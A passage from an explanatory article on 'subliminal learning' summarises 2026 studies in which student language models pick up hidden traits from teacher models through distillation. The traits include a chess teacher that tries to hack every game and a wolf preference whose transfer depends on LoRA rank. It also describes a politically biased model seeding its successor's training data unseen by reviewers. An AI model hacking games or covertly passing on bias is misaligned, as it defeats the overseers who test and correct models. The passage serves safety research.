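| Trying to hack the chess game | Numbers | 10.9% before training | 58.3% |

The students never fully matched their teachers. The chess teacher tried to hack every game, and the letter-counting teacher was right 95.2% of the time. In several of these experiments, Dubiński and colleagues strengthened the effect by giving the student the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, instead of only the token the teacher chose. They present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, and did not study how often it would happen.

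Subliminal learning may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. A student model that learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 9.1% of its answers at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% before training. Training all the weights instead eliminated the effect. It also nearly vanished when the test omitted the standard opening instructions used in training, with the rank 32 figure falling from 50.4% to 12.9%.

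*Beyond Owls* doesn't contradict this, since nearly all its students also used LoRA. The theorem is not specific to LoRA, but it covers only a single small training step, and training takes thousands. Developers still can't count on the effect being fragile, because it was reliable on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. Rewriting the data may not remove the trait either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can survive faithful paraphrasing.

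When a network copies a planner, the most important condition for hidden traits to transfer is a shared starting point. Neither Stockfish nor people share weights with the networks that learn from them, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect hidden traits in filtered chess moves or human text. The danger is greatest when developers train one version of a language model on another version's output, which is common practice. Starting the student from an unrelated model should block most of the transfer, but Cloud and colleagues found that, in small image classifiers, a student with a different starting point can pick up a trait if its behavior has first been matched to the teacher's.

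Testing the student afterwards can reveal only traits that somebody thinks to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the example of a politically biased model that writes code for its successor's training data. A reviewer would find nothing political in the code and would have no particular reason to ask the new model about politics.
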